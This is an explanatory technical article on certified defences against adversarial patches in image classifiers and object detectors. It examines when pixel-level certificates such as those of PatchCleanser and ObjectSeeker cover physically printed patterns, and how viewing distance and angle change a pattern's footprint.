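# Patch certificates and physically printed adversarial patterns

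## What a patch certificate says and what a printed pattern is

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture as a grid of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "banana". An object detector returns a list of rectangles, ideally one for every object in the picture, each with a class label and a confidence score. Someone who controls a small part of the picture and chooses its pixel values by optimisation can often change the classifier's label or make the detector miss an object. An adversarial patch is a localised pattern designed to do this.

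A patch certificate is a proof that, for a given image, no pixel values inside any allowed patch region can change the model's correct answer. A printed pattern is an adversarial patch printed on a physical surface, and it reaches the model only through a camera. Because the certificate covers only pixel values, it protects against a printed pattern only if the way the camera captures the pattern meets certain conditions.

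### The sticker and the attack set

The best-known early pattern is the sticker in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), which Brown, Mané and colleagues printed on an ordinary colour printer. A standard classifier labelled their photograph of a banana on a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker on the table, the classifier returned "toaster" with 99%. To make such a sticker, they pasted a candidate pattern into many photographs at random positions, sizes and rotations, and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to raise the average probability of the target label. This averaging lets the sticker work in photographs that weren't used to design it, though they advise readers who print it to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

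A proof needs an exact list of what the attacker may do. Let $x$ be the reference image, meaning the unpatched picture, with $W \times H$ pixels and three colour values per pixel, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $r$ be a grid of the same size that holds a 1 at every pixel inside one allowed region and a 0 everywhere else. The region set $R$ collects all the allowed regions, for example every 20 by 20 square at every position. The attack set is then

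$$\mathcal{A}_R(x)=\{\,(1-r)\odot x+r\odot\delta \;:\; r\in R,\ \delta\in[0,1]^{W\times H\times 3}\,\},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\delta$ is any picture at all. In words: the attacker picks one region, sets every pixel inside it to any value, and leaves every other pixel equal to $x$. "Equal" is meant strictly. A picture in which one pixel on the far side of the frame has shifted by one grey level is not in the set.

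The attacker may also leave some pixels inside the region unchanged. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) points out that a proof for squares therefore also covers a disc, a star or any other shape that fits inside one of those squares.

Some work on "patch" attacks uses a different attack set. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) divides the image into groups of pixels and lets the attacker alter a few groups, each by no more than a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ from its original values. This paper too gives stickers as the motivation, but a sticker can turn white paint black, so this kind of proof covers stickers only if $\varepsilon$ is large enough to allow any content.

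### What "for all" adds

Write $F$ for the defended model, meaning the network together with whatever procedure the defender wraps around it, and $y$ for the correct answer. The certificate for $x$ is the statement

$$F(x')=y\quad\text{for every }x'\in\mathcal{A}_R(x).$$

Testing cannot establish this. Even a 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image with 256 levels per colour has 784 possible positions and, at each position, $256^{75}$ possible contents, a number with 181 digits. An attack algorithm searches these possibilities efficiently but tries only a tiny fraction of them.

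Chiang and colleagues tested two defences that clean the image before classification. One of them, local gradient smoothing, dims pixels where neighbouring values change sharply, as they tend to inside a patch. Against a standard attack with a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the image, classifiers with this defence kept 78% accuracy. When the attack took the smoothing step into account, the accuracy of the same classifiers fell to 14%. The same change of attack reduced accuracy with the other defence from 56% to 13%.

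Chiang and colleagues then built the first patch certificate. For one patch position, they let each pixel inside the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and keep each pixel outside at its original value. They pass these intervals through the network layer by layer, always rounding outward, to get a lower and an upper bound on each label's score. If the correct label's lower bound is at least as high as every other label's upper bound, no content at that position can change the answer. They repeat the check at every position to complete the proof. Most later defences instead mask parts of the image or take votes over small pieces of it, but their proofs also cover all possible patch contents and positions.

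A defence can score higher in tests and still have a weaker guarantee. The 2025 benchmark *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares defences under one attack by average precision, a summary score of detection quality. With a single patch, one undefended detector scored about 32%, the certified defence ObjectSeeker raised that to about 69%, and two defences without any proof stayed above 80%. Those two may well be the better choice against that attack, but the scores give no bound on how much damage a different attack could do.

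A failed proof attempt does not show that an attack exists, because the method may have been too coarse to find a proof. Nakagawa and colleagues say explicitly that when their method's bound falls on the wrong side of zero, an attack "cannot be ruled out".

### Certified accuracy and certified recall

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defended model labels correctly and for which the certificate holds. It is a lower bound on the model's worst-case accuracy over the attack set, while accuracy under any actual attack in that set is an upper bound. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) report both numbers for German traffic signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. Their best model has a certified accuracy of 60.0% against any square patch covering 2.4% of the image, and it scores 85.7% under the patches they generated.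 Its worst-case accuracy lies between the two and could be well below 85.7%, because they optimised those patches against the undefended model and at one random position per image.

A figure like 60.0% means that every allowed attack fails on 60% of the images and that there is no guarantee for the other 40%. It is not the chance that an attack fails. The figure also applies only to a particular model and region set. With a normally trained version of the same network, the same defence certified 4.8% of the signs, because a mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The masking defence PatchCURE has 53.4% certified accuracy there against any 32 by 32 patch in a 224 by 224 image, and 81.4% accuracy without an attack.

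For detectors the unit is the object. Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and certified recall is the share of real objects that it provably still finds under every allowed attack. What counts as finding needs care. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, ask for a predicted box $b'$ with the right class that covers more than a fraction $T$ of the true box $b$:

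$$\frac{|b\cap b'|}{|b|}>T.$$

Their main results use $T=0$, so a box that overlaps the object at all is enough. Even so, certified recall is modest when the patch may lie on the object. With a square patch covering 1% of the image's pixels, it was 18.0% with one detector and 22.5% with another on the VOC benchmark, and 15.5% and 11.7% on the harder COCO benchmark. When the patch had to stay well away from the object, the VOC figures rose to 58.9% and 68.0%. They took the VOC measurements at a setting where the detector finds 80% of the objects with no attack, so certified recall could not exceed 80%. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a pattern fixed to a vehicle, because the pattern overlaps the vehicle.

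Some defences offer only a weaker guarantee, called certified detection. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines this as ensuring that every patched input that the system mislabels sets off a warning. An attacker can still force the system to raise alarms repeatedly. "Patch certificate" here always means the stronger guarantee that the system still gives the correct answer despite the patch.

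### From pixels back to print

Papers on certificates usually open with a physical threat and then prove something about pixels. Chiang and colleagues justified the patch model by arguing that a physical attacker uses stickers or paint and so can change only part of the image. Xiang and colleagues wrote that an attacker can print the patch and attach it to the scene. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a 2023 survey of 17 certified defences by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, goes further and states that photographs of a scene with a printed patch in it belong to the attack set. The survey makes this part of the definition without arguing for it, though it later notes that a patch can grow in the image as a vehicle drives towards it. More recently, Saxena and colleagues began with a small sticker on a sign, but ran every experiment with digital patches and left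 physical stickers to future work.

Studies of printing make the same assumption. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tests printed decals on model vehicles seen from above. It describes a decal as the kind of bounded region that most patch defences are built for, but it does not evaluate any defence.

The membership claim can be checked, as in the following example. A square panel, 0.5 m on a side, is fixed to a vehicle and carries a printed pattern. A camera with a 1920 by 1080 image and a focal length of 1,200 pixels photographs it. At that focal length, a surface one metre wide, facing the camera from one metre away, would span 1,200 pixels. The panel, facing the camera at a distance of $d$ metres, therefore spans $1200\times0.5/d=600/d$ pixels, which is 60 pixels at 10 m. For now, we suppose that the detector receives the full frame and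 that the region set contains every 144 by 144 square. Such a square is 1% of this image, the proportion in the ObjectSeeker tests, and it fits into the frame at 1,665,049 positions.

The pixel certificate covers the panel if four things are true:

1. The panel's footprint, the set of pixels onto which its surface projects, lies inside one region of the region set.
2. Every pixel outside that region has the same value as in the reference image.
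3. The certificate holds for the reference image, which has the same scene, camera pose and light but no pattern on the panel.
4. All of this is true in every view for which someone claims protection.

Given these, the guarantee follows at once: the photograph with the pattern is a member of $\mathcal{A}_R(x)$, and the certificate speaks for every member.

The attack set strictly requires only that all the changed pixels lie in one allowed region. This single requirement covers both the footprint and the unchanged surroundings, which are worth separating because they fail for different reasons. Distance and viewing angle determine the footprint. In the example, the panel outgrows the 144-pixel square when it is nearer than about 4.2 m, whatever the quality of the lens. Whether pixels outside the footprint change depends on the lens, the sensor and the software that processes the image. Any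 such change counts as spread. Spread does no harm while it stays within the slack between the footprint and the edge of the region. At 10 m, a 60-pixel footprint in a 144-pixel square leaves a good deal of slack.

A benchmark supplies the reference image, but on a road nobody takes that photograph on the day of the attack. Even if someone did, it might not pass. In the VOC figures above, fewer than one object in four passed when the patch could lie on the object.

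The requirement about views most clearly separates a guarantee for one image from a guarantee about a physical object. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second is 300 reference images, each of which must be certified separately, and a continuous range of camera positions contains more views than any list of frames. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to stating this requirement. It defends models that steer robot arms from camera images, and it requires the patch's projection to lie within an allowed region in each defended view. An episode counts as certified only if the check passes every time the robot asks the model for its next movements. On a real arm, with a physical patch in the scene, the defended robot completed six of ten trials, and three of the ten were both successful and certified throughout. Ten trials are too few to estimate a rate, but the drop from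 six to three gives some idea of how demanding it is to require certification in every view.

If a condition fails, the attack has not thereby succeeded. The model may still give the right answer, and only the proof is gone.

Colour is not on the list because the certificate already allows any content inside the region. If a printer cannot reproduce a saturated green, or glare washes out half the panel, the photograph is still in the attack set as long as the change stays inside the region. The proof does not depend on accurate colour, though it matters a great deal to an attacker who wants the pattern to work.

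## How certified defences use the size and shape of the patch region

A patch certificate holds whatever colours the patch contains, but it can fail if the patch covers a region of a different size or shape than the certificate allows. Every certified defence uses the set of allowed regions in its proof, though not always at the same step, so a patch that turns out larger than planned affects defences differently.

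The usual test case is a 32 by 32 patch in a 224 by 224 image, about 2% of the pixels. Suppose a defender certifies an image for that patch, but the changed area turns out to be 38 pixels wide because the camera was closer than planned or blur widened the edges.

### Voting over small pieces of the image

A defence can reduce a patch's effect by limiting how many of the network's features the patch can alter. A vision network turns an image into a grid of features, which are numbers that summarise parts of the image. A feature's receptive field is the part of the image it depends on. After two layers of 3 by 3 filters, each feature depends on a 5 by 5 block of pixels. In a deep network the receptive field may span the whole image, so a small patch can alter every feature.

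The defence PatchGuard keeps receptive fields small on purpose. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATCHCURE*, give the resulting bound. If the patch is $m$ pixels wide, each receptive field is $f$ pixels wide and neighbouring features lie $t$ pixels apart, the patch reaches at most

$$\left\lceil\frac{m+f-1}{t}\right\rceil$$

features along each axis. With $f=17$ and $t=8$, a 32-pixel patch reaches 6 features each way, or 36 in all, and a 38-pixel patch reaches 7 each way, or 49. The last step of the defence, for example a majority vote over the features, has to tolerate that many bad entries.

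Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, get a similar effect with any network. They blank out all of the image except a vertical band $s$ columns wide and classify what remains. They repeat this for every position of the band, and a band that runs off the right edge continues at the left, so an image 224 pixels wide gives 224 votes. A band can also abstain or vote for several labels, depending on the network's scores. The label with the most votes wins. Older smoothing methods drew random samples of pixels, so their guarantees held only with high probability. This method is "de-randomised" because there are few enough bands to try them all.

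The proof is a matter of counting. Let the patch occupy columns $i$ to $i+m-1$. A band overlaps it only if the band starts between column $i-s+1$ and column $i+m-1$, and there are $m+s-1$ such positions. All the other bands contain only pixels of the reference image, so their votes stay as they were. In the worst case every affected vote moves from the correct label $y$ to the same rival, so that $y$ loses $m+s-1$ votes and the rival gains as many. Write $n_c(x)$ for the votes that label $c$ gets on the reference image $x$. The answer cannot change if

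$$n_y(x)-n_c(x)\;\ge\;2(m+s-1)\quad\text{for every other label }c,$$

with one more vote needed against any rival that would win a tie.

With bands of 19 columns, a patch 32 pixels wide touches $32+19-1=50$ bands, so the correct label needs a lead of 100 votes. At 38 pixels the patch touches 56 bands and the lead has to be 112. Each extra pixel of width raises the required lead by two votes. If "stop sign" gets 160 votes on an image and the runner-up gets 50, the lead of 110 is enough for the 32-pixel patch. It is too small for the 38-pixel patch, because an attacker who moved all 56 votes would leave the stop sign with 104 and the rival with 106. The guarantee for this image holds up to a width of 37 pixels, or 36 if ties go to the rival.

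The patch width affects only the threshold that the lead must meet. Neither the network nor the bands depend on it, and Levine and Feizi found that the best band width hardly changed with the size of the patch. A defender who learns that the footprint is 38 pixels wide can therefore take the lead from the old vote counts and compare it with 112 instead of 100. Even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 224, so with the 25-column bands that Levine and Feizi used on ImageNet, no image can be certified against a patch wider than 88 pixels.

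Levine and Feizi state their theorem for square patches, but their proof for column bands depends only on the patch's width. A stripe 32 pixels wide and 224 tall has seven times as many pixels as a 32-pixel square, yet both touch 50 bands. A strip 38 pixels wide and 5 tall is far smaller than the square but touches 56 bands, so the defence needs a larger vote lead to certify against it. If the defence uses square blocks of side $s$ instead of bands, the patch's height matters too. A square patch of side $m$ touches $(m+s-1)^2$ blocks, which for 19-pixel blocks means 2,500 at $m=32$ and 3,136 at $m=38$, out of 50,176 votes. Column bands nevertheless gave higher certified accuracy in their experiments, probably because a full-height band contains more of the object.

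The early scores are now mainly of historical interest. On ImageNet, against 42 by 42 patches, Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of the images, and accuracy without any attack was only 44.6%. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) used the same scheme with a vision transformer, a network that processes the image as a set of small tiles, and certified 38.3%. Keeping only every tenth band cut the computation tenfold and lowered certified accuracy only to 36.8%. That version has about 23 votes, and the lead required for certification stays constant over ten pixels of extra patch width and then rises by two votes, so one more pixel may change nothing or may raise the required lead by nearly a tenth of all the votes.

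*Filtered-ViT* (2025) objects that such guarantees rest on assumptions about patch size and placement that do not always hold in practice. Its example is medical imaging, where artefacts can be irregular, overlapping or scattered over several regions. The objection is fair, but for a single compact patch, the vote margin at least shows how much wider the patch could be before each image loses its certificate.

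### Masks that hide the whole patch

In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) try to remove the patch instead of outvoting it. Since the patch's location is unknown, they need a covering mask set, in which every allowed patch region is fully hidden by at least one mask. A mask at every possible position would work, but a 24 by 24 mask has about 40,000 positions in a 224 by 224 image, so PatchCleanser uses fewer, larger masks.

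How large they have to be follows from their spacing. Along one axis, let the masks be $M$ pixels wide and start every $t$ pixels. A patch of width $m$ sticks out of the mask at pixel 0 only if it starts at pixel $M-m+1$ or later. If the next mask starts no later than that, it catches the patch. The masks therefore leave no gap when

$$M\ge m+t-1.$$

With the standard six masks per axis and a patch width of $m=32$ pixels, PatchCleanser's formula gives a stride of $t=33$ and a mask width of $M=64$. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each axis, giving 36 square masks.

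The defence then works in two rounds. It first classifies 36 copies of the input, each with one mask, and returns the label if all 36 agree. Otherwise, it goes through the copies whose labels differ from the majority and classifies each one again with every mask in the set added, one at a time, as a second mask. If all the labels for a copy agree, the defence returns that label; otherwise, it moves to the next copy. If no copy gives matching labels, it returns the majority label from the first round.

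To certify a reference image, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal check that the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks, this means checking 666 masked images. They prove that if the masks cover the region set and the network passes this check, the two-round defence returns the correct label for every image in the attack set.

The proof depends on one equality. Let $\mu$ be a mask that hides the whole patch, written as a grid with 0 at the hidden pixels and 1 elsewhere. Then the patched image $x'$ and the reference image $x$ are identical once the mask is on:

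$$x'\odot\mu=x\odot\mu.$$

There are three points at which the defence could return a wrong label, and the equality rules out each of them:

- **Agreement in the first round.** The copy under $\mu$ is a masked reference image, so its label is correct. The 36 copies cannot all agree on a wrong label.
- **A minority copy in the second round.** Suppose a minority copy has a wrong label. One of the second masks is $\mu$, and with it in place the copy becomes the reference image under two masks, whose label is correct. The labels for this copy therefore disagree, and the defence discards it.
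- **The majority label at the end.** If the majority label is wrong, then the copy under $\mu$ is in the minority. None of the attacker's pixels remain in it, so all its second-round labels are correct, and the defence has already returned the correct label.

If the patch is instead 33 pixels wide and covers pixels 32 to 64, the mask starting at pixel 0 ends at pixel 63 and misses the patch's last column, while the mask starting at pixel 33 misses its first. No single mask now satisfies the equality, so every first-round copy contains some of the attacker's pixels. The two masks together would hide the patch, but all three steps of the proof fail because each needs a single mask that hides it completely. In the simplest failure, 36 copies agree on a wrong label and the defence returns it without a second round. An attacker may be able to do very little with a strip one pixel wide, but the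 theorem no longer rules out a successful attack.

When the patch is 38 by 38 pixels, some mask still covers it completely at 26,244 of its 34,969 possible positions (75%), and the theorem still holds for those positions. However, the attacker can choose one of the others. The limit of 32 pixels comes from the layout of the masks, so it is the same for every image, even one that is easy to classify. In a defence based on voting, an image with a large lead in the vote tolerates a wider patch.

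A defender can plan for a larger patch than expected, since masks that hide every 64-pixel square also hide every smaller one. This lowers certified accuracy, because larger masks hide more of the object. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal certified 62.1% of the images against 32-pixel patches, 46.1% against 64-pixel patches and 20.5% against 112-pixel patches. Accuracy without an attack stayed above 80% at all three sizes, so a generous estimate of the patch size does little harm in daily use.

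PatchCURE saves time by combining this method with small receptive fields, which limit a patch's effect to a bounded block of features. It runs the early layers once, then applies the two rounds of masks to the features instead of the pixels, so only the later layers have to run again for each mask. The patch size determines how large a block the masks must hide, through the bound on features given above. In the example with 17-pixel receptive fields, a mask set planned for 6 features each way covers patches up to 32 pixels wide, and one planned for 7 covers patches up to 40. Xiang and colleagues report that the fastest versions run about as quickly as an undefended network and certify over 18 percentage points more images than earlier defences of similar speed. The newest masking defence, MRCert by Zhou and colleagues, changes the number of masks per image but still needs a covering mask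 set.

### Hiding each position several times

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, AAAI-26, 2026) drops the second round. It uses enough overlapping masks that at least $k$ of them hide the patch wherever it is. A mask of width $M$ hides a patch of width $m$ exactly when the patch's centre lies in the mask's central zone, which is $M-m$ pixels wide. Tiling the image with these zones therefore hides every patch once. To hide every patch $k$ times, *CertMask* factors $k$ into $a\times b$ and places the masks $(M-m)/a$ pixels apart horizontally and $(M-m)/b$ pixels apart vertically.

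For the 32-pixel patch, the defence uses 48-pixel masks and $k=6$, with $a=3$ and $b=2$. The central zone is 16 pixels wide. For a 38-pixel patch, the zone shrinks to 10 pixels, and at some positions only one or two masks hide the patch instead of six.

CertMask applies each mask to a separate copy of the image and classifies every copy. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If some label appears exactly $k$ times, it returns that one, assuming these are the $k$ copies without the patch. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

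That comparison is doubtful. The paper proves four theorems about coverage, but none shows that the voting rule returns the correct label. The rule could fail on a patch that uses only a 20 by 20 corner of the allowed square, which the attack set also includes. By the same geometry, at least 15 masks hide such a patch, so if the network handles masks well, the correct label appears at least 15 times instead of exactly six. The rule then falls back on the majority label, which may be wrong because most of the copies still contain the patch. Overestimating the patch size is harmless in PatchCleanser but could therefore defeat CertMask. Until someone proves the voting rule sound, the 75.5% is not a certified accuracy in the sense that the 62.1% is.

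The saving in time is also smaller than the growth rates suggest. Lyu and colleagues stress that their cost grows linearly with the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. But by their own formula, their method needs 1,176 masks in the setting above. PatchCleanser uses 36 masks, so it needs at most 1,296 classifications, and only 36 when the first round agrees, as it usually does on an unpatched image.

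### Object detectors

A mask that hides the patch may also hide half the objects in the scene, so detectors need a different approach. DetectorGuard, the earliest certified defence against patches that make a detector miss objects, used a certified image classifier to check the detector's output and raised an alert when the two did not match. The classifier's mistakes therefore affected the defence, which gave false alerts on 5.2% of unpatched images on the VOC benchmark with the detector YOLOR. It also offered no guarantee about the class of the object.

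ObjectSeeker, by Xiang and colleagues, runs an ordinary detector on 120 masked copies of the image instead of using a certified classifier. To make the copies, it draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across the image, then blanks out each side of each line in turn. In a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the vertical lines are 62 pixels apart. Unless the adversarial pattern stretches across nearly the whole frame, one of these lines lies at most 62 pixels beyond its edge. Blanking out everything on the pattern's side of that line removes the pattern, so the defence doesn't need to know its size.

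The detector also runs once on the unmasked image, and the 121 runs produce many boxes for the same object. ObjectSeeker has to remove the duplicates without letting the attacker exploit the removal. It drops a box from a masked image (a masked box) when a box of the same class from the unmasked image (a base box) covers more than a fraction $\tau=0.6$ of the masked box. It then groups the remaining masked boxes by overlap, merges each group into one box, and outputs the merged boxes with all the base boxes.

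The danger is that the patch controls the base boxes. An attacker could plant one whose only purpose is to make a good masked box disappear. Such a planted box, however, has to cover much of the object itself. Let $b$ be the true box, $b_m$ the good masked box and $b_0$ the base box that removes it. The overlap of $b_0$ and $b_m$ is larger than $\tau|b_m|$. At most $|b_m\setminus b|$ of that overlap, the part of the masked box that lies off the object, can fall outside $b$. The rest falls on the object, so

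$$\frac{|b\cap b_0|}{|b|}\;>\;\frac{\tau\,|b_m|-|b_m\setminus b|}{|b|}.$$

If the true box has an area of 100, and the masked box has an area of 60 with 6 of it outside the object, any base box that removes the masked box covers more than 30% of the object. Merging boxes only enlarges them, so the guarantee still holds after merging.

Xiang and colleagues certify an object by finding a suitable mask for every region in the region set, and they may use a different mask for each. The mask must hide the region, and the detector must then return a masked box whose bound, the right-hand side above, exceeds the required coverage $T$. The masked image contains none of the attacker's pixels, so the detector returns that box whatever the patch shows.

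Only this check uses the region set. Inference, the procedure that runs on the vehicle or camera, uses the lines, the detector and $\tau$, none of which depends on the patch. Certification needs the region set because a large enough patch would cover the object completely, and no detector could then find it. Xiang and colleagues therefore call certification against an unknown patch "impossible". If a footprint turns out to be larger than planned, the old certificate does not cover it. The operator of ObjectSeeker can repeat the check with larger regions without changing the system, whereas the operator of PatchCleanser also has to generate new masks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a defence for classifiers that return several labels per image, likewise defines the region set as an input to the certification procedure and not to inference.

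The table gives certified recall in per cent against one square patch that covers 1% of the image. "Far" means that the gap between patch and object is more than 10% of the image's height and width, "over" means that the patch overlaps the object's box, and "close" is everything in between. The detectors are set to find 80% of the objects on VOC and 60% on COCO when there is no attack.

| Defence and detector | VOC far | VOC close | VOC over | COCO far | COCO close | COCO over |
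|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectSeeker, YOLOR | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| ObjectSeeker, Swin | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
| ObjectSeeker, YOLOR, class not certified | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
| DetectorGuard, YOLOR, class not certified | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, and there the gain over DetectorGuard is up to sixfold. Position matters even more than the choice of defence. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall against a patch at any position is identical to the figure for patches over the object, so patches over the object are the hardest cases. Size also matters mostly for these patches. When they enlarged the patch from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall fell steadily for patches over the object but barely moved for far and close ones. A pattern that covers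 a few more pixels than planned therefore threatens the certificate most when it is on the object the detector has to find.

These numbers date from 2022. The 2025 benchmark *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* still includes ObjectSeeker as one of its two certified defences. It had to restrict its attacks on these two because certified defences need the number and size of patches fixed in advance. It also reports that ObjectSeeker's computation grows exponentially with the number of patches. Xiang and colleagues had already met this problem when they tested two patches of 0.5% each, and they checked 200 images and only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions. Recall for patches over the object was 5.1%, but this figure is not a real certificate because most positions went unchecked.

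### Carrying a certificate over to another shape

A certificate for squares also covers the discs and other shapes that fit inside them, and the same reasoning works for any two region sets. If every region in a set $R'$ fits inside some region of $R$, then every image that an attacker can make with $R'$ is already in the attack set for $R$, and so

$$\mathcal{A}_{R'}(x)\subseteq\mathcal{A}_R(x).$$

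A certificate covers a patch only if the patch fits inside the certified shape, and equal area is not enough. A strip with sides in the ratio 16 to 1 is four times as long as the side of a square of the same area, so the square's certificate does not apply to it.

Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker with rectangular patches of nine shapes, each covering 1% of the image, with aspect ratios from 16:1 to 1:16. On VOC with YOLOR, certified recall was between 58.8% and 58.9% for far patches and between 46.6% and 46.7% for close ones. For patches over the object, it ranged from 16.8% at 1:4 to 21.3% at 16:1, so the defence is evidently not tuned to squares. But they certified each shape separately, and an object certified against a flat strip may not be certified against an upright one. If an attacker can place a patch of any of the nine shapes over the object, certified recall cannot exceed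 16.8% and may be lower.

PatchCleanser also tests a defence that doesn't know the patch's shape in advance. The attacker may use any upright rectangle of at most 502 pixels, which is 1% of a 224 by 224 image. Each of the thousands of possible rectangles fits inside one of six larger ones, measuring 5 by 224, 12 by 83, 23 by 38, 39 by 20, 84 by 12 and 224 by 5 pixels. For example, if the rectangle's height is between 13 and 23, its width is at most $502/13$, which is less than 39, so the 23 by 38 rectangle contains it. PatchCleanser generates masks for all six and runs the usual proof. Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images was 49.8%, about 18 points lower than the 68.2% achieved when the patch was known to be a square of the same area.

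For a printed panel with a slanted or irregular outline, the safe step is to draw the smallest upright rectangle around its footprint and check whether the region set contains a region that large. In the extended version of their paper, Lyu and colleagues likewise note that their masks limit only a patch's greatest horizontal and vertical extent. A 32-pixel square turned to stand on one corner keeps the same area but measures about 45 pixels in both directions, so it no longer fits into an upright 32-pixel square. If it touches 46 columns of the image, a vote with 19-column bands needs a lead of 128 instead of 100.

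## How viewing angle and distance change the outline of a printed pattern

A flat print stays in one piece in the image, but perspective can make it too large or the wrong shape to fit the region that a certificate covers. From any camera position, a flat, rectangular print appears inside the four-sided figure whose corners are the images of the print's own corners, so checking those four points is enough to tell whether it fits into a certified region.

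### The pinhole camera and the homography

In the pinhole model, every ray of light enters the camera through a single point and travels straight on to the sensor. Measure positions in metres from that point, with $X$ to the right, $Y$ downwards and $Z$, the depth, along the direction in which the camera looks. A scene point then lands at the pixel coordinates

$$u=f\,\frac{X}{Z}+x_c,\qquad v=f\,\frac{Y}{Z}+y_c,$$

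where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $(x_c,y_c)$ is the image centre. The division by $Z$ makes near things look large. The camera matrix $K$ does the same job. It turns the vector $(X,Y,Z)$ into $(fX+x_cZ,\;fY+y_cZ,\;Z)$, and dividing by the third entry gives $u$ and $v$.

Two photographs of the same flat surface are related by a homography, a 3 by 3 matrix that maps each pixel of the surface in the first photograph to its position in the second. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, write it as

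$$H=K\left(R-\frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\right)K_0^{-1}.$$

Here $K_0$ and $K$ are the camera matrices of the two views, and $R$ and $t$ are the rotation and shift that convert positions from the first camera's coordinates to the second's. The unit vector $n$ is perpendicular to the surface and points towards the first camera, which is at distance $d$ from the surface.

The formula holds because any point $P$ on the surface satisfies $n^{\top}P+d=0$, so $-n^{\top}P/d=1$. The point's position relative to the second camera is $RP+t$, and since multiplying $t$ by $-n^{\top}P/d$ doesn't change it, this position equals $(R-t\,n^{\top}/d)P$. The formula's outer matrices convert the first photograph's pixels into rays and the new positions back into pixels.

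The panel from the earlier example is a square 0.5 m on a side, viewed by a camera with a 1920 by 1080 image and a focal length of 1,200 pixels. If the camera moves from 5 m to 4 m while facing the panel, then by the formula every distance from the image centre grows by a factor of 5/4, and the panel's footprint grows from 120 to 150 pixels on a side. Rolling the camera about its viewing direction rotates the image by the same angle, whatever the focal length. Forward movement is a plain zoom only when the surface faces the camera. Durand and colleagues work out the case of a ground plane, whose nearer parts grow faster than its farther ones.

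The formula works only if the surface is flat, the lens distortion is known and already corrected in software, and nothing blocks the surface. An obstruction hardly matters for the outline of a pattern, because something like a lamp post in front of the panel hides some of the print and makes the footprint smaller.

### Why a flat print stays inside its corners

Every point $P$ of a flat rectangular print is a weighted average of its four corners $C_1,\dots,C_4$, so $P=\sum_i\lambda_iC_i$ with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. Let $Z_i$ be the depth of corner $i$ and $c_i$ its position in the image. Projecting $P$ gives

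$$p=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_iZ_i\,c_i}{\sum_i\lambda_iZ_i}=\sum_i\mu_i\,c_i,\qquad \mu_i=\frac{\lambda_iZ_i}{\sum_j\lambda_jZ_j}.$$

If all four depths are positive, the new weights $\mu_i$ are also at least 0 and add up to 1. The image of $P$ is therefore a weighted average of the projected corners and lies inside their quadrilateral. Perspective changes only the weights, which is why the middle of a slanted panel doesn't appear halfway between its edges. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives the general rule that perspective maps convex sets to convex sets when depth is positive. This condition fails only if part of the print is level with the camera or behind it, as when a vehicle drives under a banner.

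The same argument applies to a print with a different outline if a convex polygon is drawn around it. Cutting the shape into convex polygons and projecting each one is tighter. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) model a stop sign this way, using eight polygons, in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*.

The edge of a footprint rarely falls exactly between two pixels, and a pixel that the print only partly covers can still change. A footprint $L$ pixels long can therefore touch $\lceil L\rceil+1$ columns, so the panel at 5 m may need a region 121 pixels wide instead of 120.

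### Moving closer

For a small flat panel of area $A$ near the image centre, at distance $Z$ and turned by an angle $\theta$ away from the camera, the footprint covers about

$$\frac{f^2A\cos\theta}{Z^2}$$

pixels. Halving the distance quadruples the area. The table gives the figures for the 0.5 m panel when it faces the camera. Its last column is the side of the smallest upright square that contains the footprint after the camera or the panel has rolled by 45 degrees.

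| Distance | Side of footprint (pixels) | Share of the frame | Upright square after a 45° roll (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 60 | 0.17% | 85 |
| 5 m | 120 | 0.69% | 170 |
| 4.2 m | 143 | 0.98% | 202 |
| 2.9 m | 207 | 2.06% | 293 |
| 2 m | 300 | 4.34% | 424 |

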